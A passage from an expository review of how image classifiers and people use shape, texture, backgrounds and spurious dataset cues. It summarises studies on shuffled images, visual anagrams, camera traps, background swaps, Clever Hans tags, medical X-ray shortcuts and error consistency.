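The older ResNet-50, like people, lost the most accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle. It relies on texture less than on local shape, which supports the title's "not biased towards texture". But when texture was suppressed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the network lost ten times as much, so it still relies on texture far more than people do. The original claim about texture bias was largely about this difference between networks and people.

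The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, but the modern one trained for longer and on more heavily altered pictures. It kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, while the other kept 28%. Some of the alterations blank out rectangles or paste in pieces of other pictures, which resembles shuffling, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped. CLIP kept almost exactly as much accuracy as people did, but it may not have succeeded on the same pictures.

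### What the shuffle destroys

A 6 by 6 grid on a picture 224 pixels wide has squares about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits inside one square in only 25 of its 1,369 possible positions, so after the shuffle about 98% of these patches cross a seam between squares. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which cannot use global shape at all, would also lose most of its usual evidence. The 72% loss shows that ResNet-50 depends on intact patterns a few tens of pixels wide, but these could be contours or coarse textures, such as brickwork or a giraffe's coat, which also break at the seams.

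Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges to the picture. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying just the seams, two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the older ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 54%, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%, so roughly half of the loss occurred with every part of the object still in place. ConvNeXt V2, a more recent CNN, kept 91% with the seams and 35% with the shuffle. The seams also interrupt some real contours, so this test does not isolate the effect of the added edges, but the seams make the older network's dependence on local shape look larger than it probably is.

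The rule for counting answers had a smaller effect. A network's answer counted only if the ImageNet labels within one everyday category had a total probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead counted the most probable category, whatever its probability, the older ResNet-50 kept 36% under the 6 by 6 shuffle instead of 28%.

The results also depend on which categories are tested. Sixteen broad categories such as cat, car and airplane rarely require close attention to surfaces, but many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels do. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000, average relative accuracy with texture suppressed was 62%, compared with 80% for the broad categories, so fine distinctions seem to depend more on texture. Local shape was still the most important cue, with average relative accuracy of 24% after shuffling, and the network relied on it more than on texture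 in 88% of the categories. Exceptions included zebra, corn, stone wall and guacamole.

### Matching the damage

A larger drop in performance after shuffling than after filtering might mean only that shuffling degraded the images more. There is no obvious way to match a level of blur to an amount of shuffling. Measures of low-level change don't solve this problem, since moving a photograph five pixels to the side sharply lowers its score on standard measures of preserved shape without making the object any harder to identify.

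Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, looked for a common scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several sizes and positions, and then calculated how well these measurements separated the 16 categories:

J = spread between category averages / spread within categories

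damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(intact pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for instance, the damage is 0.25, regardless of which alteration caused it. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of two alterations and compared the networks at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring, which suppresses texture, than from the alteration meant to disrupt shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite order.

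However, Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. They replaced the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur, and the shuffle with a distortion that stretches the picture like a rubber sheet. Stretching bends contours but doesn't cut them, so it leaves much of the local shape that the shuffle destroys. An ordinary blur also softens contours, and by one of the study's measures it preserved only 57% of the shape information. In a preliminary comparison, at one setting of each alteration and before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more from the blur. The new alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal.

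Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage scale to the same 800 pictures they used to measure separability, keeping up to 512 dimensions, so some of the separation between intact categories may be specific to those pictures. They state that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, pictures and measurements they chose. Even so, they have shown that reasonable removal tests can rank shape and texture differently for the same CNN.

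### Why preference and reliance can differ

Suppose a network scores each category by adding 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. An ordinary cat photograph gives "cat" 5 points. A cat with elephant skin gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2, so the network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict. But if a filter removes the texture from the ordinary photograph, "cat" still has 2 points and no other category has any, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. The network therefore doesn't rely on texture, even though it always prefers texture to shape.

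If some objects, such as bottles and knives, have no distinctive texture, the network can recognize them only by shape, and removing shape leaves it guessing. Across the whole collection it will then rely more on shape than on texture, although it still follows texture whenever both are present and disagree. The standard ResNet-50 could therefore have a shape bias of only 22% on the original conflict images and still lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing.

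### Medical and aerial pictures

The cues a network relies on also depend on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on five collections of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images, using the same simple procedure. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections. This makes sense for photographs of skin and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. One medical collection, of chest X-rays, had no colour to begin with. Texture mattered for some collections, such as tissue and blood cells, and hardly at all for others.

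On all five aerial collections, suppressing texture greatly reduced performance, while shuffling did less harm than it did on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas have no standard outline and are distinguished largely by their surface pattern. Training the network on ImageNet first reduced the loss from removing texture or colour in aerial images by up to 20%. The same architecture therefore relied on different cues depending on the task and its earlier training.

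### Textured squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that CNNs are texture-biased after all, and that because their architecture causes the bias, neither more data nor altered training pictures will remove it. Kayyam shares the objection to the textured backgrounds of the original conflict images, and adds that Burgert and colleagues' filters leave traces of the cue they are supposed to remove.

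Kayyam's own experiment avoids photographs. The training pictures, 28 by 28 pixels, show either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, in varying sizes and positions. A network can therefore learn the task perfectly from either cue. Kayyam trained each network from scratch on 5,000 pictures, ten times over, without altering the pictures during training, and tested it on four kinds:

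- squares with stripes and circles with dots, as in training;
- squares with dots and circles with stripes;
- texture alone, covering the whole picture;
- shape alone, without the distinguishing texture.

The networks were almost perfect on the first kind of picture. When the cues conflicted, their answers followed texture, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict and removal tests therefore agreed, at least for these pictures. However, the texture-only pictures contain more texture than any training picture, much like the textured backgrounds Kayyam objects to.

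Kayyam's architectural explanation of the bias is harder to accept. It attributes the bias to CNNs' small filters and to pooling, which merges responses from neighbouring positions and so discards exact spatial relations. But the experiment also included a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The perceptron has neither small filters nor pooling, yet it also followed texture, so convolution can't be necessary for the effect. Kayyam writes that the perceptron's reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone".

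A simpler explanation is that almost any learner would probably find the texture first in these pictures. Stripes and dots differ across the whole interior of a shape, while the outlines of a square and a circle differ only at the corners. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 113, so the two differ by only about 31 pixels, and where those pixels fall changes with the shape's size and position.

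Kayyam found that a CNN relied more on shape when it kept only the strongest responses in each layer, with no change to the data or the loss. The benefit disappeared on textured digits and textured pictures of clothing. This shows that architecture can influence cue use, but not that it is the root of texture bias or that training can't overcome it.

Earlier work also counts against the stronger claim. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained CNNs on images with conflicting shape and texture and found that they learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Architecture had a measurable but small effect on texture bias. The results for the two ResNet-50s in Burgert and colleagues' test, which had the same design but different training, support the same conclusion.

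Kayyam and Burgert and colleagues disagree less about shape than their titles suggest. The abstract of Kayyam's paper, published as *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes most evidence for shape bias to "reliance on local fragments". Burgert and colleagues also found that CNNs rely on local shape, which they count as shape, whereas Kayyam reserves the word for the structure of the whole object. Shuffling a photograph removes both local and global shape, so testing for global shape requires pictures in which only the arrangement of parts changes.

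### Object anagrams

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pictures of this kind, each from 16 square tiles. The same tiles can form a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in another.

The researchers used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, following a written description. At every step, they obtained one correction that would make the current picture more like a wolf. They then rearranged the tiles and obtained a second correction that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. After returning the pieces of the second correction to their original places, they added it to the first:

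combined correction = correction for order 1 + (correction for order 2, with the rearrangement undone)

After many steps, the same tiles could be arranged to form either animal. The full set has 72 pairs across nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

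This requirement makes the test strict. A network that used only the collection of tiles, regardless of order, would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could classify about half of all the pictures correctly and still score zero. Guessing at random among nine categories gives a score of 1/81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise merely because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

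Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, and their scores ranged from almost zero to nearly human level. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right. The best models were vision transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or on captioned pictures. Training that made models more shape-biased on conflict images improved their anagram scores little or not at all. Across all 86 models, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in scores.

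The most informative comparison is between two models with the same basic design, ViT-B/16. One was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other, SigLIP, was trained to match pictures with text, as CLIP is. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost equal, at 76.35% for the label-trained model and 74.96% for SigLIP. But on the anagrams, the label-trained model scored 23.61% (17 pairs) and SigLIP scored 77.78% (56 pairs).

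These two models are a real example of the situation described with rule A and rule B. Their ImageNet results gave no reason to expect them to differ on the anagrams, and someone who looked only at those results might have preferred the model that got 17 pairs right. The comparison also shows that a vision transformer can relate distant patches but won't necessarily learn to use their arrangement. Training made the difference here, but the comparison can't show which part of training was responsible, because the models learned from different pictures and different targets. They also answered in different ways. The label-trained model used its own output categories, while Doshi and colleagues compared SigLIP's description of each picture with the category names.

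The style of the pictures might also explain why some models fail. The generator was instructed to make paintings in black paint on a grey background, which a model trained only on photographs has rarely seen. Doshi and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the pictures. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same tiles were more alike than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained on text and pictures, the tiles dominated in the early layers, but by the end the animal mattered and the tiles made no difference. ResNet-50 evidently doesn't work out the animal from the tiles, but the unfamiliar style could be one of the reasons.

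The test may also not require the whole outline. Adjacent tiles may form an ear or an eye that identifies the animal. Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets to check whether such details were enough. The versions that use 9, 17 and 33-pixel squares got two, one and four pairs right, respectively, although their first answers were correct for between 41% and 61% of ImageNet's photographs. Details up to 33 pixels wide are therefore not enough, at least for these networks. But each tile is 64 pixels wide, so a model could still succeed by recognising a head that spans two or three tiles.

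### Blocking the exchange between patches

To find out how the successful models classify the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues interfered with DINOv2 during the task. The version they used, which scored 61.11%, cuts each picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. These patches are much smaller than the tiles, and they exchange information in a series of processing stages called blocks.

The researchers restricted this exchange in one block at a time, letting each patch draw either only on patches within one or two steps of it or only on patches further away. If recognition depends on relations between distant parts, limiting patches to nearby ones should do more harm.

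Limiting patches to their close neighbours sharply reduced the score in the middle blocks and had less effect in the early and late blocks. Limiting them to distant patches changed the score little or not at all. The label-trained ViT-B/16, which had done badly on the anagrams, depended less on exchange between distant patches.

However, the first restriction cuts off far more patches than the second. A patch away from the edge has only 13 of the 256 patches within two steps, counting itself, so the first restriction cuts off 243 patches and the second cuts off 13. Some of the difference in their effects may therefore reflect how much information each one blocks. The concentration of the effect in the middle blocks is stronger evidence, because each restriction cuts off the same number of patches in every block. This concentration suggests that the model first processes small patches locally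 and then reinterprets them in the context of the rest of the picture.

*When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up by the same group (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the influence of context in these middle blocks makes the score collapse. The successful models also kept information about each patch's position intact into the deeper layers, which a model needs to tell a wolf from an elephant made of the same tiles.

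The anagram score also correlates with other abilities, more strongly than shape bias does. Over the 86 models, its correlation with the tendency to classify by the foreground object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. These correlations don't show that global shape causes the other advantages, since extensive training may improve several abilities at once.

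### Texture, local shape and global shape

BagNets and the shuffling experiments both suggest that standard CNNs rely mainly on patterns a few tens of pixels across when they classify photographs. How much of this evidence is texture and how much is local shape remains unsettled. Their ranking changed when Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffle with stretching and the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur. The question may have no general answer, because the boundary between texture and shape depends on scale. For example, a single hair is a contour, but thousands of hairs together form the texture of fur.

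The evidence on global shape is clearer, and it complicates the view that people rely on shape and networks on texture. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine large squares and rearranged them, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy. Evidently they don't need the whole outline to name an object in a photograph, since a part such as a dog's head is still recognizable in the wrong corner. The older ResNet-50 lost more accuracy, but it too could usually recognize objects without the correct arrangement.

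In the anagrams, only the arrangement of the parts distinguishes the two answers. People could use it, but the ordinary ResNet-50 mostly could not. This suggests that people and standard networks can both name a photograph from its parts, but people can also use the arrangement when the parts fit two animals equally well. SigLIP and DINOv2 have at least some of that ability, which could not have been inferred from their scores on ordinary photographs.

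## Backgrounds, watermarks and other dataset cues in real images

Researchers built the textured cats, shuffled photographs and anagrams to separate one cue from another. Ordinary image collections also contain cues that no experimenter put there. Cows mostly stand on grass, photographers stamp their names in the corner, and one hospital's X-rays look slightly different from another's. These cues are spurious, meaning that they correlate with a category in a particular collection but aren't part of what defines it. Researchers check whether a network uses a spurious cue by testing it on pictures from another source, where the correlation no longer holds, or by editing the cue in or out. They often call such a check an audit.

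### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when they sense heat or movement. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing or the light. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal, such as coyotes, bobcats and birds.

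They further trained an ImageNet-trained InceptionV3 on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. On pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites, the network named the wrong animal 19% of the time. At nine sites not used in training, it was wrong 41% of the time. The sites are in the same region and the overall mix of species was similar, so unfamiliar animals probably don't explain the higher error rate.

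To reduce the influence of the scenery, Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a rectangle around the animal and trained the network again. The error rate fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, which had been 22 percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. The test doesn't show exactly which cue caused the remaining difference, because the rectangles include some background and the sites also differ in lighting, type of camera and the angle from which animals appear.

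The network's performance at new sites improved slowly with more training pictures. By a rough estimate, it needed 10,000 training examples of an animal to do as well at new sites as it did at familiar ones with 500. Locating animals transferred better than naming them. Systems trained to draw a box around each animal scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), which presents a collection of night-time pictures from Japanese farmland and woods, still lists classification at new sites among the central problems of the field.

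### Swapping the backgrounds

A controlled test has to change the background while keeping the object the same. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad categories: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set has 450 pictures per category.

To make pictures of the background alone, the researchers removed the rectangle containing the object and filled the hole with repeated copies of a strip from the rest of the photograph. They avoided software that paints in a plausible filling, because it might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect. To swap backgrounds, they traced the object's outline with an algorithm, cut the object out and pasted it onto the background of another photograph.

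Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds evidently carry a lot of information about the object, but an ordinary network doesn't necessarily use it, as with the local patches in BagNets. Networks trained on all of ImageNet classified only 12 to 21% of the background-only images correctly.

The swaps give a better measure of use. Pasting an object onto any new background leaves rough edges, which could confuse a network by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of pasted picture:

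background gap = accuracy with a background from the same category − accuracy with a background from a random category

Images with matching backgrounds and images with random backgrounds both have rough edges, so the effect of the edges cancels out when the two are compared. One ImageNet-trained network scored 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 6 to 14 points for ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine categories. The researchers could not fully explain why ImageNet training reduced the gap. Training on narrower categories reduced it by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same categories made almost no difference.

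For 87.5% of the objects in the study, the researchers could find at least one background that made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. This is the worst case found by a deliberate search, and a random background usually didn't cause this error. The researchers also estimated that a network needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, which it classified correctly in the original but not on a random background. The true share is probably lower, because that count includes pictures the network got wrong only because the object had been pasted onto a new background.

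Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at guessing the category from the background alone, yet lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. So a network can get better at using a cue while depending on it less.

### Backgrounds at a distance

A random background may mismatch an object slightly, as when a duck appears on a beach, or severely. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used image-generating software to fill the holes and checked the results by eye. They then pasted cut-out objects from 918 categories onto these scenes.

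Their measure of mismatch comes from the last layer of a trained classifier, which has a list of weights for each category. Two categories with similar lists tend to get high scores from the same pictures. The distance between them is:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights

Bersch and colleagues put the distances on a common scale, averaged them over ten classifiers, and ranked every category by its distance from the original object in each scene. Across 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest to the most distant pairings. The background therefore still affected the models of 2026, though they identified most objects mainly from the objects themselves. On plain backgrounds, six representative models lost only 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the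 original photographs.

The same six models, shown only the scenes, named the missing object's exact category 13% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories nearest to the right one. Xiao and colleagues had found much weaker results with their repeated strips, perhaps because the strips look less like a real scene. Some trace of the object may also have survived in the filling, despite the checks.

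The steady decline depends on how the researchers define distance. It also appeared when they took distances from models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, but not when they used a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns or CLIP's descriptions of the category names. They did not check whether people would rank the mismatches the same way. In some scenes, accuracy was higher with more distant objects, and this happened more often in human surroundings than in natural ones.

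A background can cause a network to misclassify an image in two ways. The network may fail to detect the object, or it may detect the object but give the background more weight. Bersch and colleagues looked for both in ViT-B/16 by measuring which category each patch of the picture favoured. In some of the errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer was still wrong. The correct category was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that promoted the second answer when its evidence was concentrated in one part of the picture raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to choose the rule. But in most of the extra errors at greater distances, the network failed to detect the object, and there was little sign of it in any patch.

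### People use backgrounds too

Reliance on backgrounds distinguishes networks from people only if people rely on them less. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) compared networks and people directly in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, after merging ImageNet's labels into 127 categories. They trained one copy of AlexNet on objects cropped from their surroundings and another on photographs with the objects blacked out.

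| | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 18% |
| AlexNet, trained on the same kind of picture | 75% | 42% |

People were better with objects and the network was far better with backgrounds. However, the background network had practised on 289,031 pictures with blacked-out objects, while the people simply knew the list of categories. On the full list of 1,000 labels, an AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs named only 3.8% of the backgrounds correctly, compared with 14.4% for the specially trained copy. The comparison therefore shows how much a network can extract from backgrounds if it has nothing else to learn from. It says less about what a network does with an ordinary photograph. (The black rectangles also give away the object's size and proportions.)

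People rely on context when they can't see an object well. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), people saw a box marking where an object would appear, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for the object. They named 14% of the smallest objects correctly when the surroundings were removed, and their accuracy was 4.7 times as high with the full scene. For the largest objects, accuracy was only 1.1 times as high with the full scene as without it.

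People, too, did worse when Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into unsuitable scenes than when the objects had no surroundings. A moderately blurred scene still helped, but cutting the surroundings into many small pieces and rearranging them reduced the benefit. Surroundings that kept only the scene's texture statistics did not help. People seem to use the type of place and its layout rather than its surface patterns.

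The older evidence on this point may partly reflect guessing. In early experiments, people saw line drawings and chose between possible answers, so someone who had seen a street might choose "fire hydrant" without having made out the object. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* recounts critics' objection that these experiments had not allowed for such guessing. Researchers have since asked people to type the name instead, though this doesn't completely rule out guessing from the scene. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, add that later studies had trouble reproducing the effect with the older method. The possibility of guessing matters little for a comparison with networks, because a network that labels an object "fire hydrant" based on the street is making the same guess.

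*Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020) tested people and networks on objects from 27 categories, shown on white, matching or mismatched backgrounds. Forty people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds before a pattern replaced it. They did best on white backgrounds, worse on matching ones and worst on mismatched ones. The networks, ResNets with 6 to 152 layers, also did worst on mismatched backgrounds, but they did at least as well on matching backgrounds as on white.

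A real scene hindered people even when it matched the object, probably because they first had to find the object in it. The networks had an easier task here because their objects were larger and always in the centre. The shallowest network depended most on the scene and did better with a matching background than with none. The background made much less difference to the deepest networks.

People and networks both use the scene to recognize objects, and both are less accurate when it is misleading. The scene helps people most when the object is small or hard to make out. The swapping experiments suggest that the scene influences networks even when the object is large and clear, though it influences deeper and more accurate networks less.

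### Tags, logos and passers-by

A scene can be a reasonable guide to an object, but a copyright notice is not, and a person would rarely think of using one. When a model succeeds by using such a cue, researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression.

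The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two models for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 categories. One was a CNN that was first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises measurements of small patches and adds up the evidence. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% for the CNN and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

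To see which parts of a picture produced an answer, the researchers passed the score for "horse" backwards through the model, dividing it at each step among the inputs that had contributed to it. At the end, every pixel p has a share R(p), which can be negative, and the shares add up to the score:

score = Σ R(p), summed over all pixels

The largest shares fell on the horse and rider for the CNN, but often on the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

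A score can be divided up in several ways, so a map of these shares is only a clue to what the model uses. Editing the picture is a stronger test. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

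So models trained for the same task won't necessarily all use a spurious cue in the collection. The CNN had an advantage here, because it had already been trained on many kinds of animal in ImageNet and was then trained further on a later edition of the collection. But it used a different spurious cue. The researchers had made its pictures square by repeating the pixels along the border, which gave photographs of aeroplanes a band of plain blue. When they filled the space differently, the CNN's scores for "aeroplane" changed markedly. They had missed this cue when inspecting individual maps and found it only after a program grouped maps with similar patterns.

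Models that learn without category labels can have the same problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined which features make such models treat two pictures as similar. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. A simple classifier that used CLIP's image representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck was 85.0% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture.

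In photographs of fish, CLIP and two self-supervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded mainly to the people holding the fish. BagNets had likewise recognised the tench by an angler's fingers. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the photographs with people and balanced the number of each kind of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Photographs with people may also be harder for other reasons, but a network trained with labels was generally more stable in these tests.

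Some cues are invisible to people. In the same study, a simple program searched for defects in manufactured goods by comparing each picture with pictures of flawless items. It missed 4% of the defects. When the researchers switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that improved their quality but removed some very fine detail, the program missed 26%. It had relied on this detail, most of which had nothing to do with the defects.

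People found these cases by looking at particular categories, so the cases don't show how many models have similar faults. A search across ImageNet gives a better idea. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) examined the features that a network used for each category and had people pick out those that did not belong to the object. They then collected photographs containing only the spurious feature. Standard classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird". This search can find only cues that a person recognises as spurious in a picture, so it would miss the fine detail in the factory photographs.

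### Guessing which collection a picture came from

Tags and logos are examples of the traces people leave when they put together an image collection. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested for any such traces by training a classifier to identify which collection a photograph came from, and it did far better than chance. They also found that models trained on one collection did poorly on others.

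Collections have since become much larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with photographs from YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from CC and DataComp, both drawn from the wider internet. They trained a modern CNN on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty human volunteers averaged about 45%.

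Even AlexNet, an older network, reached 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. To check that the network needed real differences between the collections, Liu and He drew several sets at random from one collection and trained a network to tell them apart. With enough pictures, the network could not learn to do so.

They tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The four exceptions all included both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same archive of web pages, so collections from the same source are evidently harder to tell apart. A follow-up, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), reduced the pictures to one kind of information at a time. Networks could still tell the collections apart well above chance from outlines alone, so the differences include what the pictures show and not just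 their colours or file quality.

Networks that learn to name objects are not trained to find these differences, but a model can pick them up without such training. In another experiment, Liu and He trained a model on the mixed pictures without any labels, then fitted only a final layer to name the collection. It was right 78% of the time.

Information about an image's source does no harm if every category is equally common in every collection. But if most of the pictures in one category come from a single source, a model can recognise the source as a shortcut to the label. Researchers have begun to check for this in medicine. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes a study that used the same test on 15 public collections of brain scans.

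### Hospitals, markers and diet

Medical collections often combine pictures from hospitals with very different patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana University.

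They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, scoring X-rays only by hospital system, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861. A CNN could also identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays.

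A CNN trained to detect pneumonia in the combined X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To test whether the unequal rates of pneumonia were responsible, the researchers selected training X-rays so that the rates were either equal at the two hospitals or ten times as high at one as at the other. The tenfold difference improved results at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. This is unusually good evidence because it links the failure to the shortcut and not just to a change of hospital. However, in two of the study's five comparisons, networks did not do significantly worse at an outside hospital.

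The same problem was extreme in early collections of COVID-19 X-rays, which often took the images of infected and uninfected patients from different places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that networks trained on such collections were almost perfect on new X-rays from the same sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks responded to the edges of the X-rays and to the letters that technicians place there to mark left and right. When the researchers used an image generator to alter an uninfected patient's X-ray so that a network would classify it as infected, the generator changed these marks, among other things.

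Kauffmann and colleagues recreated this situation with a model already trained on medical images and text. They combined 2,597 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic with 535 from a public COVID-19 collection that includes both infected and uninfected patients. A classifier based on the model's descriptions was 88.6% accurate, giving the infected and uninfected groups equal weight. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients in the COVID-19 collection as infected.

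The fault seems to come from writing on the X-rays. The model treated two pictures of infected patients as similar because both had text on them, and the uninfected patients' X-rays in that collection came from the same kind of source. Overall accuracy had hidden the fault because the NIH pictures were numerous and easy to recognise as coming from the NIH.

While these studies had a real disease to detect, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained CNNs to predict something that a knee X-ray should not reveal, which was whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. X-rays carry traces of the patient's sex and race and of the clinic that took them, and eating habits vary with all of these. A researcher who had asked a more plausible question could easily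 have mistaken the same AUC for a medical discovery.

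## Comparing errors, similarity judgements and internal representations

In the tests described so far, researchers first choose a cue they suspect matters, such as texture, scenery or a copyright tag, then set it against another cue, remove it or paste it into images. They can also compare people and networks without choosing a cue first, by checking whether both misclassify the same images and whether both treat the same images as similar.

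### Errors on the same pictures

Suppose a person and a network each name 80% of 1,000 pictures correctly. If they used the same cues, the same pictures should tend to defeat both. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this as error consistency. They counted the pictures on which two observers were both right or both wrong, then allowed for the agreement that two unrelated observers would reach by chance. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂:

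expected agreement = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure is Cohen's kappa, which works like the Fleiss' kappa described earlier but compares two observers. By chance, two observers who are each 80% correct would both be right on 64% of pictures and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In 1,000 pictures, each observer makes 200 errors, and they share 100 of them, compared with 40 expected by chance.

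Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in terms of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.375 is what would result if one copied the other's success or failure on 37.5% of the pictures and performed independently on the rest.

The measure only records whether each answer is right or wrong, so a person who calls a bear a dog counts as agreeing with a network that calls it an oven. High consistency doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two algorithms that produce the same sorted list by different steps. Low consistency is more informative, if a higher score was possible.

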